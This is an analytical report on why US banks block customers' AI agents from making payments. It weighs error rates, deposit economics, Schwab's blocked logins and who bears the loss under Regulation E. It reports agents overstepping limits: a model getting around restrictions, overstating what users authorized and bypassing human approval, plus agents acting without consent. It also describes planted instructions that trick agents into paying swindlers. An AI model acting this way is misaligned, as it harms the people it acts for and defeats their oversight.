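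The closest figure to a rate for everyday work comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own use of Fable 5.1. In the September system card, Anthropic reported that the model got around restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses. In some of these cases it overstated what the user had authorized. One task can take dozens of responses, so the rate per task could be higher, and the figure includes only what the monitoring caught. In separate tests, the underlying model ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models did, and less often falsely claimed to have finished a task. But it was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass a requirement for human approval.

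Nearly all these figures describe Claude because Anthropic publishes more of them than its competitors do, so they give no reason to think other companies' agents overstep less.

### A million payments a month

If 100,000 customers each had an agent make ten payments a month, and the agents got 1 payment in 1,000 wrong, there would be 1,000 wrong payments a month, or 12,000 a year. Each customer would have about a 1% chance of a wrong payment in a given month and about an 11% chance over a year. At $140 each, the wrong payments would total $140,000 a month. A large bank could afford that, but its staff would also have to handle 1,000 complaints a month, trace the money and decide who should bear each loss.

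The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, since none of the tests measured ordinary payment errors. That rate would be a reason to keep agents out only if people made fewer errors. People mistype amounts and forget due dates, and an agent that made 1,000 mistakes a month while preventing 3,000 late payments might leave customers better off.

The calculation also spreads the errors evenly, at about 33 a day, which might be realistic for honest mistakes. Planted instructions would cause errors in clusters, because many customers will use the same agent and a message that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. If 5,000 of the customers receive the same message on the same morning and their agents follow it 1% of the time, 50 customers pay the swindler. At 25%, 1,250 do, perhaps before anyone at the bank notices. Average error rates don't capture this risk, which gives banks a better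 reason for caution than the 1,000 scattered mistakes do.

### Whether human approval would be enough

Many of these mistakes would do no harm if the customer had to approve each payment, so a bank could require approval instead of banning agents from paying. Bank of America favors such approval. Scalable Capital relies on it for trades but still bars agents from making payments.

A customer's approval can show that she meant to make a particular payment, which is the one check a token can't provide. The bank has to request that approval itself, because a misled agent may repeat a swindler's description of the payment, and Fable 5.1 has at times exaggerated what a user had authorized. If the bank's own app shows the payee and the amount, the customer can compare them with the bill. But if the agent handles her email and she has never seen the bill, she can learn very little from a plausible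 name and amount.

A customer who approves each payment also has to keep paying attention. If the agent gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong and makes ten a month, the average customer would approve payments for more than eight years before seeing a wrong one. By then she will probably be tapping "approve" without reading. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, has warned that agents can create risks faster than human overseers can catch them, as PYMNTS reported.

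A bank could deal with this by letting an agent pay companies the customer has paid before, up to a monthly limit, and asking her only about new payees and unusually large sums. The $140 electricity bill would go through without a request, but the bank would ask her about the mistaken $1,400 payment or a first payment to a swindler. The monthly limit would cap the losses from mistakes that nobody noticed.

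This would work much better on an approved connection than with a shared password, because the bank would know which app was making the request and could set limits for that app alone. With limits and well-designed approval, such a connection could satisfy all four of Athinathan's checks for the payments that matter most. The security case for refusing every payment would then be much weaker, though the case for refusing password logins would remain. Some customers would still approve payments they had misunderstood, so the question of liability, which Bank of America wants to settle first, would remain open.

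## The case for letting customers' agents pay

The money in a checking account belongs to the customer, and customers have long been able to appoint someone else to spend it. A father can give his daughter a power of attorney, and a small company can let its bookkeeper pay suppliers but not withdraw cash. The case for agent payments is that banks could treat software in much the same way, with a named agent, a list of what it may do and a limit on what it may spend. Some critics also suspect that the banks' rule is meant less to protect customers than to keep trillions of dollars in deposits on which banks pay little or no interest.

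### Appointing a helper

US law already partly supports customers who want to use agents. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their account data, and its definition of a consumer includes an agent acting for that person. Congress presumably had human agents in mind. The right also covers only information, so it helps a customer who wants software to read her balance but not to pay her bills.

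The comparison with a bookkeeper is a good argument for an approved payment channel but a poor one for password logins. The bank knows who the bookkeeper is and has her signature on file, and her employer can sue her if she steals. The bank has no such record of an agent that logs in with a customer's password. It does have a record of an agent that uses an approved connection, and the company behind that agent could sign a contract.

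Richard Crone, who runs the payments consultancy Crone Consulting, wants banks to build such a channel. In American Banker's June 2026 article *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, he said that banks already support data access through intermediaries like Plaid, and that the next step is to extend that infrastructure to incoming agents. Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consulting firm Capco, warned in the same article that banks that fail to adapt will become "a ledger in the background". Both were talking about what is good for banks, and consultancies profit when banks take on large projects. Neither said customers have a right to use an agent, though Crone's channel would let them.

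For the $140 electricity bill, a capped permission might let the agent pay only the power company, up to $200 a month. If it pays $200 by mistake, the customer has a $60 credit with a company she already uses. This works only if the customer alone can change the payee and the cap, in the bank's own app.

Caps would be most useful against the attacks that banks have most reason to fear, in which one message misleads many agents at once. If such a message led 1,250 agents to send $10,000 each, customers would lose $12.5 million. A $200 cap would limit the total to $250,000 even if the agents could pay anyone, and a fixed list of payees would bring it close to zero. Caps help less with small mistakes, such as paying the same bill twice.

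Britain's competition regulator has already ordered the country's nine largest current-account providers to let approved apps move money between a customer's own accounts, within limits the customer sets. The apps don't have to be AI agents, but a bank could enforce the same limits on an app that is one.

### Robinhood and Coinbase

Robinhood lets customers' agents do more than any of the firms that announced restrictions in October. Since May, agents have been able to trade and make card purchases without approval for each transaction. Cohen doesn't mention agents being allowed to transfer money to other people's bank accounts, so Robinhood may still be withholding the kind of payment that worries banks most. An agent that can both trade and use the card could still do a lot of damage in a day, although these transactions are easier to contain than transfers and the card's credit limit caps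 spending.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened to agents in June. Like Robinhood, it lets them manage a customer's investments, and they can also try to earn more on idle cash. In its announcement, Coinbase said that people increasingly use the internet through agents instead of apps, and it offered itself as the "trading and spending account" for those people. According to American Banker, Coinbase and Robinhood both hope customers will bring whichever agent they already like.

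Neither Cohen nor American Banker reports how many customers have connected an agent through these programs, how much money the agents have handled or how often one bought something its owner didn't want. Such figures should be the best evidence in the dispute, since they would come from real customers using real money. Robinhood's decision shows that one regulated US broker thought the risk acceptable. Judging whether it was right would require the number of unwanted transactions per thousand, the average loss and the share of the money recovered, preferably alongside the same figures for customers who trade by hand.

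Robinhood also makes more money when customers trade more, so it has a commercial reason to admit agents. Anyone who discounts the banks' caution because it protects their deposits should discount Robinhood's openness for a similar reason.

### Card numbers made for agents

The card networks are building ways for agents to pay without using a bank's website. In June Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership to let agents make "tokenized" payments from inside OpenAI's models. In a tokenized payment, the network replaces the customer's card number with a stand-in, whose use it can restrict, such as to one agent or one shop. When the agent presents the stand-in, the network matches it to the real card and asks the bank that issued the card to approve the charge. The customer can cancel the stand-in without replacing her card.

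The same week, Mastercard released Agent Pay for Machines with about 30 other companies, including Stripe. The service lets software pay other software. For example, a small business owner's agent might buy a web address and pay for hosting within a budget.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are all large card issuers, so an outside agent that can't pay from a Chase customer's checking account may still be able to pay with her Chase card. The bank can defend this difference on safety grounds, because card charges are easier to reverse and a restricted stand-in for the card number is much less dangerous to share than a password. The bank also benefits commercially, because it earns a fee on the card purchase and an agent with only a card can't move the customer's savings to a competitor.

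Banks may eventually lose the fees. Mukherjee (2026) suggests in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* that agents may prefer cheap state-backed payment networks such as Brazil's Pix, and cites a McKinsey estimate that agents put $75 billion to $160 billion of payments revenue at risk worldwide.

At least one large bank has tested letting an AI agent pay from a deposit. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits* describes an experiment by HSBC and the Chinese technology company Ant Digital in which an agent found a digital service, used it and paid for it. The agent paid with a tokenized deposit, which is a bank balance recorded on a blockchain, and HSBC ran the risk checks. The experiment is not open to customers. It shows that a bank can build a way for agents to pay, but one trial can't show how often agents would misuse it.

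### Talks with Meta

Some of the banks that block agents are helping to design an official means of access for Meta, according to one writer, Beliūnas (2026), in the financial technology newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*. This could be Poppy, Meta's standard for agents to identify themselves, or a separate arrangement for payments. In September, Beliūnas had predicted that large banks would block unidentified agents, build their own and later sell access. By 26 October, he wrote, they had blocked agents and built their own, and were negotiating the sale of access.

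Bank of America's work with agent providers fits this account, since a bank planning to keep agents out for good would have little reason to talk to those providers. According to 张's *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, described that work on CNBC.

Charging for access would not be new, since JPMorgan already charges Plaid for customer data under an agreement the two companies announced in September 2025. A fee for payments wouldn't prove that safety had been a pretext, because it costs money to vet an agent, monitor its payments and handle complaints. But customers would probably pay part of the fee, and a small developer might not be able to afford a fee that Meta could.

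### Why investors sold bank shares

Investors reacted to Muse weeks before the banks announced their rule. As Muse overtook ChatGPT to become the top free app in the United States, shares of JPMorgan and Wells Fargo fell more than 3%, according to International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026). Schwab fell 6.1%. *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs' "consumer inertia" basket, made up of shares in companies whose customers rarely shop around, lost more than 7% in six trading sessions.

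The sell-off shows that investors thought agents could hurt these companies' profits, but not that they expected agents to move money by themselves. International Business Times attributed the fall to worry that Muse would help people find cheaper providers, which it could do just by giving advice.

### Sløk's "agentic bank run"

Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, described this worry in Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* on 27 September. He noted that the average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5.0%. Muse and similar agents could soon move household cash into the higher-paying accounts automatically. If every household used an agent this way, banks could lose much of the low-interest deposits that fund their lending, which Sløk thought would be a problem for the whole financial system.

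In Sløk's version of a bank run, depositors withdraw to earn more interest rather than out of the usual fear that the bank will fail. Apollo competes with banks for savings and in lending, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

Suppose a household keeps $10,000 in checking for a year. SoFi, one of the companies Sløk mentioned, pays 4.5%, according to 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026).

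| Where the $10,000 sits | Rate | Interest in a year | Gain over checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average checking account | 0.1% | $10 | |
| Lowest alternative rate | 3.3% | $330 | $320 |
| SoFi | 4.5% | $450 | $440 |
| Highest alternative rate | 5.0% | $500 | $490 |

The household needs to keep some of the money in checking to pay bills. If the agent leaves $1,000 there and moves $9,000, the household still gains $288 to $441 before tax, enough to cover two or three $140 monthly electricity bills.

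For the banks, the sums are much larger. About $1.6 trillion of the deposits at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo earns no interest, a figure that PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) credits to the Financial Times, not to Sløk. At 3%, the cost would be:

$1.6 trillion × 0.03 = $48 billion a year

Albu gives $47 billion, presumably because the exact balance is slightly below $1.6 trillion, and says that amount is close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings.

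The calculation assumes that the banks start paying 3% on all of this money. But people and companies will always keep some money in checking to cover payments, whatever an agent recommends. The total also includes business accounts, whereas Sløk was writing about households. If a quarter of the money moved, or earned 3% where it was, the cost would be $12 billion. That lower figure assumes that the banks can pay more to customers who would otherwise leave without raising the rate for everyone else.

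It also assumes that interest rates don't change and that banks don't make up the loss by raising fees or charging more for loans. It compares a pre-tax cost with after-tax profit. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a deductible cost of $47 billion would reduce after-tax profit by about $37 billion, which is closer to two-fifths of the banks' earnings than to half.

Other estimates cover different sets of deposits. A Reuters calculation, reported by The Jerusalem Post, assumes that competition from agents raises the average rate on the $3.8 trillion in US savings accounts from about 1.9% to roughly 4%, which would cost banks about $79 billion a year. McKinsey's base case, which Mukherjee cites, puts $65 billion of net interest income from retail and commercial deposits at risk. The estimates overlap, so they can't be added together, but each is large enough to give banks a motive for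 the rule.

If banks lost this much, savers would gain most of it. Sløk's note described better returns for households as a danger, as David Sirota, a journalist and critic of Wall Street, points out in *Wall Street Just Admitted The Economy Relies On Theft* (2026). Sirota read the note as an admission that banks depend on underpaying their customers. "Theft" goes too far, since customers get payment services in return for the low rate and are free to leave.

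Beliūnas points out that most of the money would stay in the banking system, though agents would change who gets paid for holding it. SoFi, for example, owns a bank, which can lend the deposits it attracts. The more likely danger is to particular banks. Hedges, in *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, singles out community banks, which rely more on cheap deposits.

### Scharf's reply

Charles Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the fear completely overblown on his bank's earnings call on 13 October, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). He argued that products with higher rates have existed for a long time and that customers who want them can switch online quickly.

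A similar prediction about deposits has failed before. Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, recalls pundits in 1999 predicting that internet-only banks would dominate retail deposits within a decade, but none of the newcomers survived as an independent company. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, likewise found that technical hurdles and inertia make a mass sweep of deposits unlikely any time soon. Her American Banker colleague Vigna (2026) was more concerned, and in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up* thought Sløk was only slightly premature.

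Scharf's reply is weak because people often don't do what they easily could. Tom Brown, a banking analyst whom Hedges quotes, imagines an agent that moves spare cash to earn an extra 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points of interest. On $10,000 that is $5 to $10 a year. Hardly anyone would fill in an application form for $10, but an agent could do it repeatedly.

In 2013 the Chinese payment app Alipay began offering Yu'e Bao, a money market fund that customers could use without leaving the app. *The End of the Inertia Premium* argues that Chinese savers already knew about higher yields but moved their money only when it took a single tap. By 2017 they had moved $268 billion of idle cash into the fund, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*. No AI agent was involved, and Yu'e Bao had the advantage of being in an app that people already used for payments.

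Something similar happened earlier in the United States. In the 1970s, federal rules capped the interest banks could pay on deposits, and according to Hedges, Merrill Lynch's Cash Management Account drew more than $200 billion of cheap deposits away from them within five years. Congress let banks offer competing accounts in 1982, and they kept most of their customers by paying more. This suggests banks would survive Sløk's scenario but lose some of the profit they now make from customers' inertia.

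The view-only rule also helps preserve the inertia Scharf is relying on. A view-only agent can tell a customer that she is losing $320 a year, but she must then open the new account and arrange the transfer herself, or at least let the agent do so at the other bank. Many people will intend to do this and never will. The Dallas Fed made the general point in August 2026 that deposits stay put partly because moving them is a nuisance, and that AI agents could remove some of that nuisance.

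If Scharf believes what he said, Wells Fargo has little commercial reason to keep agents out. Beliūnas nevertheless lists it among the firms that have restricted outside agents since mid-October, although the bank announced no such policy that month. Such a restriction would fit a security motive. But Scharf was speaking to investors just after the shares fell, and he would have wanted to calm them whatever he believed.

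### Smart Cash and Charley

JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, which is meant to move money automatically between a client's checking account and higher-yielding products in a brokerage account, according to PYMNTS. Sløk expects Muse to do something very similar, but with Smart Cash the money would stay with JPMorgan. *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits*, by the consultancy Curinos, also notes reports that at least one of the largest US banks is testing an agent that moves customers' money to better yields, though this may be Smart Cash itself.

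Schwab's AI assistant, Charley, is less of a rival to Muse. Schwab introduced it in late September for ordinary investors and plans to offer it through its business for financial advisers. Cohen doesn't say that it moves money.

A bank that bars other companies' agents while building its own invites suspicion, and Smart Cash plainly serves JPMorgan's interest in keeping customers. Mukherjee recommends this approach for corporate clients, writing that banks that supply the agents can keep both the relationship and the deposits. But a bank concerned only with safety would do the same. JPMorgan knows what its own software does, needs no shared password and can set in advance both accounts in a transfer between accounts in the same name.

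Smart Cash counts slightly against the deposit theory, because it would move some of JPMorgan's cheapest deposits into products that pay the customer more. A bank determined to keep paying nothing on those deposits would not build it. JPMorgan probably expects some of this money to move anyway and wants it to go to another JPMorgan account.

Schwab also earns a good part of its income from clients' idle cash, but it lets some clients trade through language models. Cohen doesn't say whether those models can buy money market funds. If they can, they could already raise a client's return without moving money out of Schwab.

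A customer might reasonably prefer an outside agent because a bank's own agent has little reason to recommend a competitor. Hedges agrees that a bank-branded agent built to sell more products would damage customers' trust. But he doesn't think outside agents work for customers either, because AI companies want their data and attention. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and a developer could take a commission from the bank its agent recommends. Competition among agents would help only if customers could see who paid each agent's developer.

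### Evidence that would reveal the motive

Banks can want both to prevent fraud and to keep cheap deposits, and most of what they have done so far fits both aims. The aims lead to different choices in a few cases.

| Choice or record | What a security motive would produce | What a deposit motive would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to the customer's own account at another bank | Banks allow them early, along with bills from known companies | Banks allow them last or never |
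| Tests for agents | Outside agents can qualify by meeting the standard set for the bank's own | Outside agents have no way to qualify |
| Fees for access | Fees follow the cost of vetting and monitoring | Fees rise with the balances that agents move away |
| Contracts with developers | Limits on amounts and payees | Bans on comparing rates or recommending competitors |
| Internal papers from before the block | Reports of fraud and mistaken payments | Forecasts of lost deposits |

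How a bank treats transfers between a customer's own accounts would probably reveal the most about its motives. If she has already confirmed the receiving account with the bank, such a transfer is among the safest payments an agent could make, because a misled agent can't use it to pay a swindler and she can usually send the money back. It is also the payment that would cost the bank most under Sløk's scenario. A bank worried mainly about fraud should be willing to allow it, with a cap, well before it lets agents pay strangers.

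None of the four banks and brokers with a public policy lets outside agents make any such payment, so nobody can apply that test yet. They do let approved software read balances, which is how an agent would find idle cash. A bank that cared only about deposits would have wanted to block that access too, though the right to account data in the Dodd-Frank Act might have prevented it. But Albu reports that lenders raised the movement of idle deposits with regulators at about the time they restricted agents, so deposits were clearly among their concerns.

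Regulators may also worry about deposits, because a bank can fail if too many leave at once. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November that agents could speed up a run and move deposits faster than banks can respond, as EconoTimes reported in *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He was concerned that many people would be relying on a few similar models. This is a serious reason to slow large transfers when many customers' agents try to withdraw money at the same time, but it is no reason for a bank to refuse a $140 electricity payment.

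## How many customers try it, and what harm has been seen

Both sides base their arguments mainly on what agents could do. The best figures on what customers have tried come from Schwab, and they are tiny. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, gets regular reports of blocked logins and discussed them publicly three times in October. There is even less evidence of harm. Anonymous bankers have described worrying behavior by agents, but press accounts of their remarks give no figure for money lost.

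### Wurster's three counts

*After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (McKay, 2026) covered an interview Wurster gave Bloomberg TV on Friday 16 October. According to the subheading, Wurster said that only "a relative handful of dummies" were trying to have agents move their money. "Handful" is Gizmodo's word, but Wurster gave a rough number, and he gave different numbers on other occasions.

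| Date | Occasion | How many | What he was counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Schwab's earnings call | "not many" | Blocks of "one of the different agents", from a daily report |
| 16 October | Bloomberg TV | "in the tens and twenties" | Blocks of "the big agents" in a week |
| 28 October | Conference for advisers | "30, 40, 50 times" | Login attempts in a week by "a particular AI agent" |

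Wurster's two counts may not measure the same thing, so the apparent doubling in 12 days may not be a real increase. On television he could have meant all the big agents together or each of them separately, while at the conference he spoke of one agent, which he didn't name. PYMNTS wrote that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Naming Muse was a reasonable guess, since it was the agent Wurster had discussed on Bloomberg.

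### About one attempt per million accounts

Charles Schwab's *Record June Core Net New Assets Grew 47% Year-Over-Year to $62.7 Billion* (2026) gives a total of 48.0 million client accounts at the end of June. With Wurster's highest number, that makes:

50 attempts ÷ 48 million accounts ≈ 1 attempt per million accounts per week

Leaving out workplace plans and bank accounts changes the rate little. Schwab had about 39.94 million active brokerage accounts at the end of July, according to Pulse 2.0's *Schwab* (2026), so 50 attempts would be 1.25 per million accounts. The rate per client is somewhat higher because one client can hold several accounts.

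Wurster's figure leaves out any agent that Schwab fails to recognize. His phrase "the big agents" suggests that the firm's software looks for well-known products and could miss an obscure one. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that the fraud-prevention company Darwinium found 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. Telling good agents from bad ones is slightly different from telling agents from people, but a bank that struggles with one probably struggles with the other.

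If ten agents were each making 50 detected attempts a week, and Schwab caught only 1 attempt in 100, the true number would be 50,000 a week, or about one for every 960 accounts. Both assumptions are meant to overstate the count. McKay reports that the weekly figure had not reached the hundreds by 16 October, so even 500 detected attempts is probably too many. It is fairly safe to conclude that very few Schwab clients were sending agents to log in with their passwords that month.

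It is harder to say how many Schwab clients wanted an agent to log in for them. An agent that fails may try again, so 50 attempts could come from 10 people. But blocking also lowers the count, because an agent that got in might return several times a week for years, while one that Schwab blocks soon stops trying. The count mostly reflects first tries and a few retries, so it can't be compared with the regular use Schwab would see if it let agents log in.

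Muse was also only five weeks old at the earnings call and seven weeks old at the conference. Instinct still required an invitation.

Schwab is also a poor guide to demand for bill payment because it is a brokerage, with only 2.38 million banking accounts in July. A customer who wants an agent to pay her electricity bill is much more likely to send it to Chase or Bank of America. Neither bank gave a number for such attempts in the October statements that reporters quoted.

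### Unwilling or unable

Wurster thinks clients don't want outside AI agents in their accounts. He said on Bloomberg that people love AI but are "not willing to turn their financial accounts over to them just yet". Cohen reported that at the conference, Wurster called it good news that few clients seemed interested in giving up their credentials. McKay also saw the low count as a sign of good sense.

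The other possibility is that clients would like to use agents but don't try because they know they can't. Schwab has followed its rival Fidelity in restricting logins by fintech companies and other third parties that use a client's credentials, according to EMARKETER's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown*. The approved route, the limited trial that EconoTimes described, was barely open in October.

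Most clients probably didn't know about the block, though. Someone who installed Muse and wanted to use it with Schwab would have discovered the block by running into it, and Wurster's report would include that attempt if Schwab recognized the agent. So the low count is evidence that few clients were eager to hand over a password, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would let an agent act through a channel that didn't require one. The growing group of clients who trade through language models and APIs suggests that some would, though Wurster gave no figure for that group.

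Surveys show more interest than Schwab's logs do, partly because they also count simpler uses of AI. PYMNTS's research arm reports that 37% of AI "power users" already use AI as their main tool for "managing finances and banking". Power users are by definition the keenest group. If they were a tenth of adults, the 37% would be 3.7% of adults, though the true share depends on how the survey defined power users and whom it asked. "Managing finances" can also mean asking a chatbot whether a budget makes sense, which requires no account access. The same research found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, so someone in the 37% could easily be glad that her bank won't let an agent pay without asking.

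Web traffic is weaker evidence. Oliver Wyman's *Will AI agents separate banks from their customers?* cites an Adobe Analytics finding that AI-driven traffic to US banking sites rose by 1,200% in six months, but the starting level may have been very low. If AI had accounted for 1 visit in 10,000, it would now account for about 13 in 10,000. A visit may also just be a person following a chatbot's link to a page of mortgage rates.

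### What the bankers told Axios

On 22 October, six days before Wurster told advisers how rarely agents tried to log in, Axios published a much more alarming account. According to Mills, major US banks were detecting unauthorized agents inside customer accounts, and some of the agents were attempting actions that appeared independent of the customer's instructions. Some banks had also tracked agents contacting their call centers. Bank executives called the situation horrifying. Banks were making "day after" plans to quickly secure customers' accounts or restore access to them if the worst happened.

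Mills did not name the sources for any of this. "Unauthorized" here mostly means that the bank had not approved the agent, since the customer had generally supplied the login. The serious claim is that the agents "appear" to act independently, and Mills is right to be cautious, because the same sources said that many banks can't tell whether a customer is directing an agent. For example, a bank might be suspicious of a transfer that an agent set up at three in the morning, even though the customer had asked for it before going to bed. One executive could not tell whether a user had authorized an agent or whether it had gained access on its own, which is a worrying gap in the bank's knowledge but not a report of a break-in.

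A block on the login page doesn't stop these calls. Mills doesn't say why the agents called. An agent locked out of an account might call to have the password reset, or it might only ask about a fee. Wurster's figures wouldn't include either kind of call, since he was counting logins on Schwab's sites.

Mills gives no number of agents, accounts or banks affected, no sum of money, and no case that another reporter could check. It is unclear whether any of the actions that agents seemed to take on their own succeeded, or whether any customer complained. A complaint would be better evidence than the bank's impression, because the customer knows what she asked the agent to do.

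Later articles dropped some of the caution. On the same day, Barmann (2026) wrote in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* that banks were seeing agents "conducting unauthorized activities", without the qualifier "appear". The next day, Dunya News opened its story by describing the Axios report as one about agents "taking actions independent of user instructions", but restored the qualification a few lines later. Barmann's article and the opening of the Dunya News story both rest on the Axios report, so they are not independent evidence.

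In the Dunya News story's own reporting, two people familiar with the situation confirmed that banks were blocking agents, and a person in the banking industry said that some customers had shared their logins. The story doesn't quote any of them as having seen an agent disobey a customer.

A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents. This is the only on-the-record statement about rogue agents in either story, and it differs from the anonymous reports that banks had seen them. They could both be true, because Mills wrote that some banks, not all, had detected unauthorized access. Morgan Stanley may also have had agents in its accounts that it did not recognize.

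### Harm on the record

None of these reports documents a customer who lost money because an outside agent made a payment from a bank account. The harm they do document involved consumer agents but no banks. McKay mentions a Guardian report from September that Muse had given someone's home address to a stranger, and Instinct had earlier sent emails without its user's consent.

Few losses have been recorded, which could mean that agents are harmless, that banks blocked most of them, or that few people had tried them. Schwab's numbers suggest that low use is a large part of the explanation. If 1,000 people had each had an agent make ten payments from a bank account by late October, and agents got 1 payment in 1,000 wrong, there would have been ten wrong payments in the whole country. Most would have been small, and it would not be surprising if no newspaper had reported any of them.

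National fraud statistics can't show how much harm agents have caused. The totals American Banker cites, $12.5 billion from the Federal Trade Commission and more than $16.6 billion from the FBI, are for 2024, before Muse existed. Even in a current total, agent losses of $1 million a month would be far too small to notice, at about 0.1% of the FTC figure. Some losses would never be counted as fraud. The industry source in the Dunya News story said a transaction can't be considered unauthorized if the customer shared their credentials, and a bank that takes this view may record an agent's mistake as an ordinary payment.

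Blocking agents also does harm, and the evidence on that is not much better. Darwinium found that many organizations turn away legitimate bots, losing an average of $3 million a year each in revenue, and 62% put the loss at $1 million or more. These are the organizations' own estimates, they cover other industries besides banking, and Darwinium sells software that helps solve the problem. The estimates also cover only what businesses lose. Customers whose agents can't pay a bill may lose time or pay a late fee, and nobody appears to be tracking those losses.

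### Data that would settle it

Some of the missing figures should be easy to produce. Schwab could report how many clients were behind its blocked logins and how many of them tried again. Banks could ask on their payment dispute forms whether an AI agent made the payment. Meta could report how many Muse users have saved a bank password, which would capture the attempts that banks fail to detect.

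Robinhood is in a better position than any of them because it lets agents act. Robinhood's accounts for agents keep the agent's money separate, set limits and include a switch that shuts the agent off, according to American Banker. Because the money is separate, Robinhood should be able to tell an agent's trades from the customer's own. But its results might look better than a bank's would, because a customer who sets aside $500 for an agent to invest has less to lose than one who gives an agent access to her whole checking account.

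The most convincing evidence would come from a trial. A bank could offer a random group of customers an approved connection with a low payment limit. The number who signed up would show whether people don't want agents or can't use them. The bank could then randomly assign half of those who signed up to let the agent pay their bills, while the other half kept paying by hand.

Such a trial need not be large. Suppose people get 1 payment in 1,000 wrong and the bank wants to know whether agents get 2 in 1,000 wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of payments needed in each group is roughly:

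7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

If each customer makes ten payments a month, that is 2,350 customers in each group for one month, or fewer than 800 for three months. The trial would need more customers than this, because those who use the same agent will tend to be affected by the same mistakes. A bank with tens of millions of customers could still run the trial in one quarter.

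The bank would learn much less about swindlers from the trial. At the rates assumed earlier for planted instructions (1 in 1,000 payments exposed to an attack, and 1% of attacks working), 23,500 payments would include about 24 attacks, and most likely none would succeed. To measure the risk, the bank would have to send the agents its own fake invoices, with the customers' consent, and count how many the agents tried to pay.

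## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money

Jamie Dimon warned on JPMorgan's October earnings call that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts must take responsibility for that decision, 财联社 reported. Beliūnas called the legal effect of sharing a password a "liability transfer", meaning the customer bears a loss the bank would otherwise cover. That is broadly true when the agent makes a mistake, much less certain when a criminal takes over the agent, and no longer true once the customer has told the bank to keep the agent out.

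### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects people when someone takes money electronically from their personal accounts without permission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the act through Regulation E and publishes official comments on how to read it. The protection generally doesn't cover wires, securities trades or business accounts, so it wouldn't help a Schwab client whose agent sold the wrong shares.

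A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes this definition, which has an exclusion that is very important for agents. The definition does not cover transfers by anyone to whom the customer "furnished" the "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them.

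The CFPB defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that a customer can use to start a transfer. A password qualifies, and Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) explicitly lists "username and password." A customer who types her password into an agent's browser has therefore furnished an access device, much as a father does when he tells his daughter his bank card PIN.

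Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer whose family member or co-worker goes beyond what the customer allowed is "fully liable" for the transfers until the customer notifies the bank. If a father asks his daughter to withdraw $100 and she withdraws $600, he can't recover the extra $500 from the bank.

That comment is about people, and in Regulation E a "person" can be a company but not a piece of software. A bank would therefore have to argue that the customer gave her password to Meta or to Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct. That argument is reasonably strong for an agent that runs in a company's cloud, but weaker for one on the customer's own laptop, where nobody else may ever hold the password. In that case, the bank could argue that she initiated the transfer herself, using the agent as a tool, and she would bear the loss on that reading too.

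### The customer's share of an unauthorized transfer

If a transfer counts as unauthorized, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. The best-known limit is $50. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article on the banks' new terms, gives this limit for a lost or stolen card reported within two business days. The limits also apply to a stolen password. For a theft of $2,000, the customer's share would be as follows.

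| When she tells the bank | Most she can lose | Least the bank must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone stole the password | $50 | $1,950 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the transfer | $500 | $1,500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent the statement | $500 of this transfer, plus all of any further theft after day 60 that an earlier report would have prevented | $1,500 of this transfer |

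A customer's carelessness alone doesn't raise these limits, whether she wrote her PIN on her card or unwisely trusted an agent. If the dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized.

None of this helps a customer whose transfer falls under the exclusion. She can lose the full $2,000, and the bank owes her nothing under Regulation E.

### One $2,000 transfer

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password and asks it to send $2,000 in rent to her landlord. The table shows whether she or the bank would bear the loss. It splits hijacking into two cases because the law probably treats them differently.

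| What happens | Who bears the loss | How settled the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the landlord, as she asked | The customer has no claim | Settled |
| The agent misreads her request and pays her former landlord | The customer, for all $2,000 | Settled for a human helper, untested for software |
| An outsider's planted text leads the agent to pay a swindler | Probably the customer | Open to serious dispute |
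| A thief copies the password from the agent's storage and logs in himself | Probably the bank, apart from the customer's $50 or $500 | The customer has the better argument, but some banks' terms point the other way |
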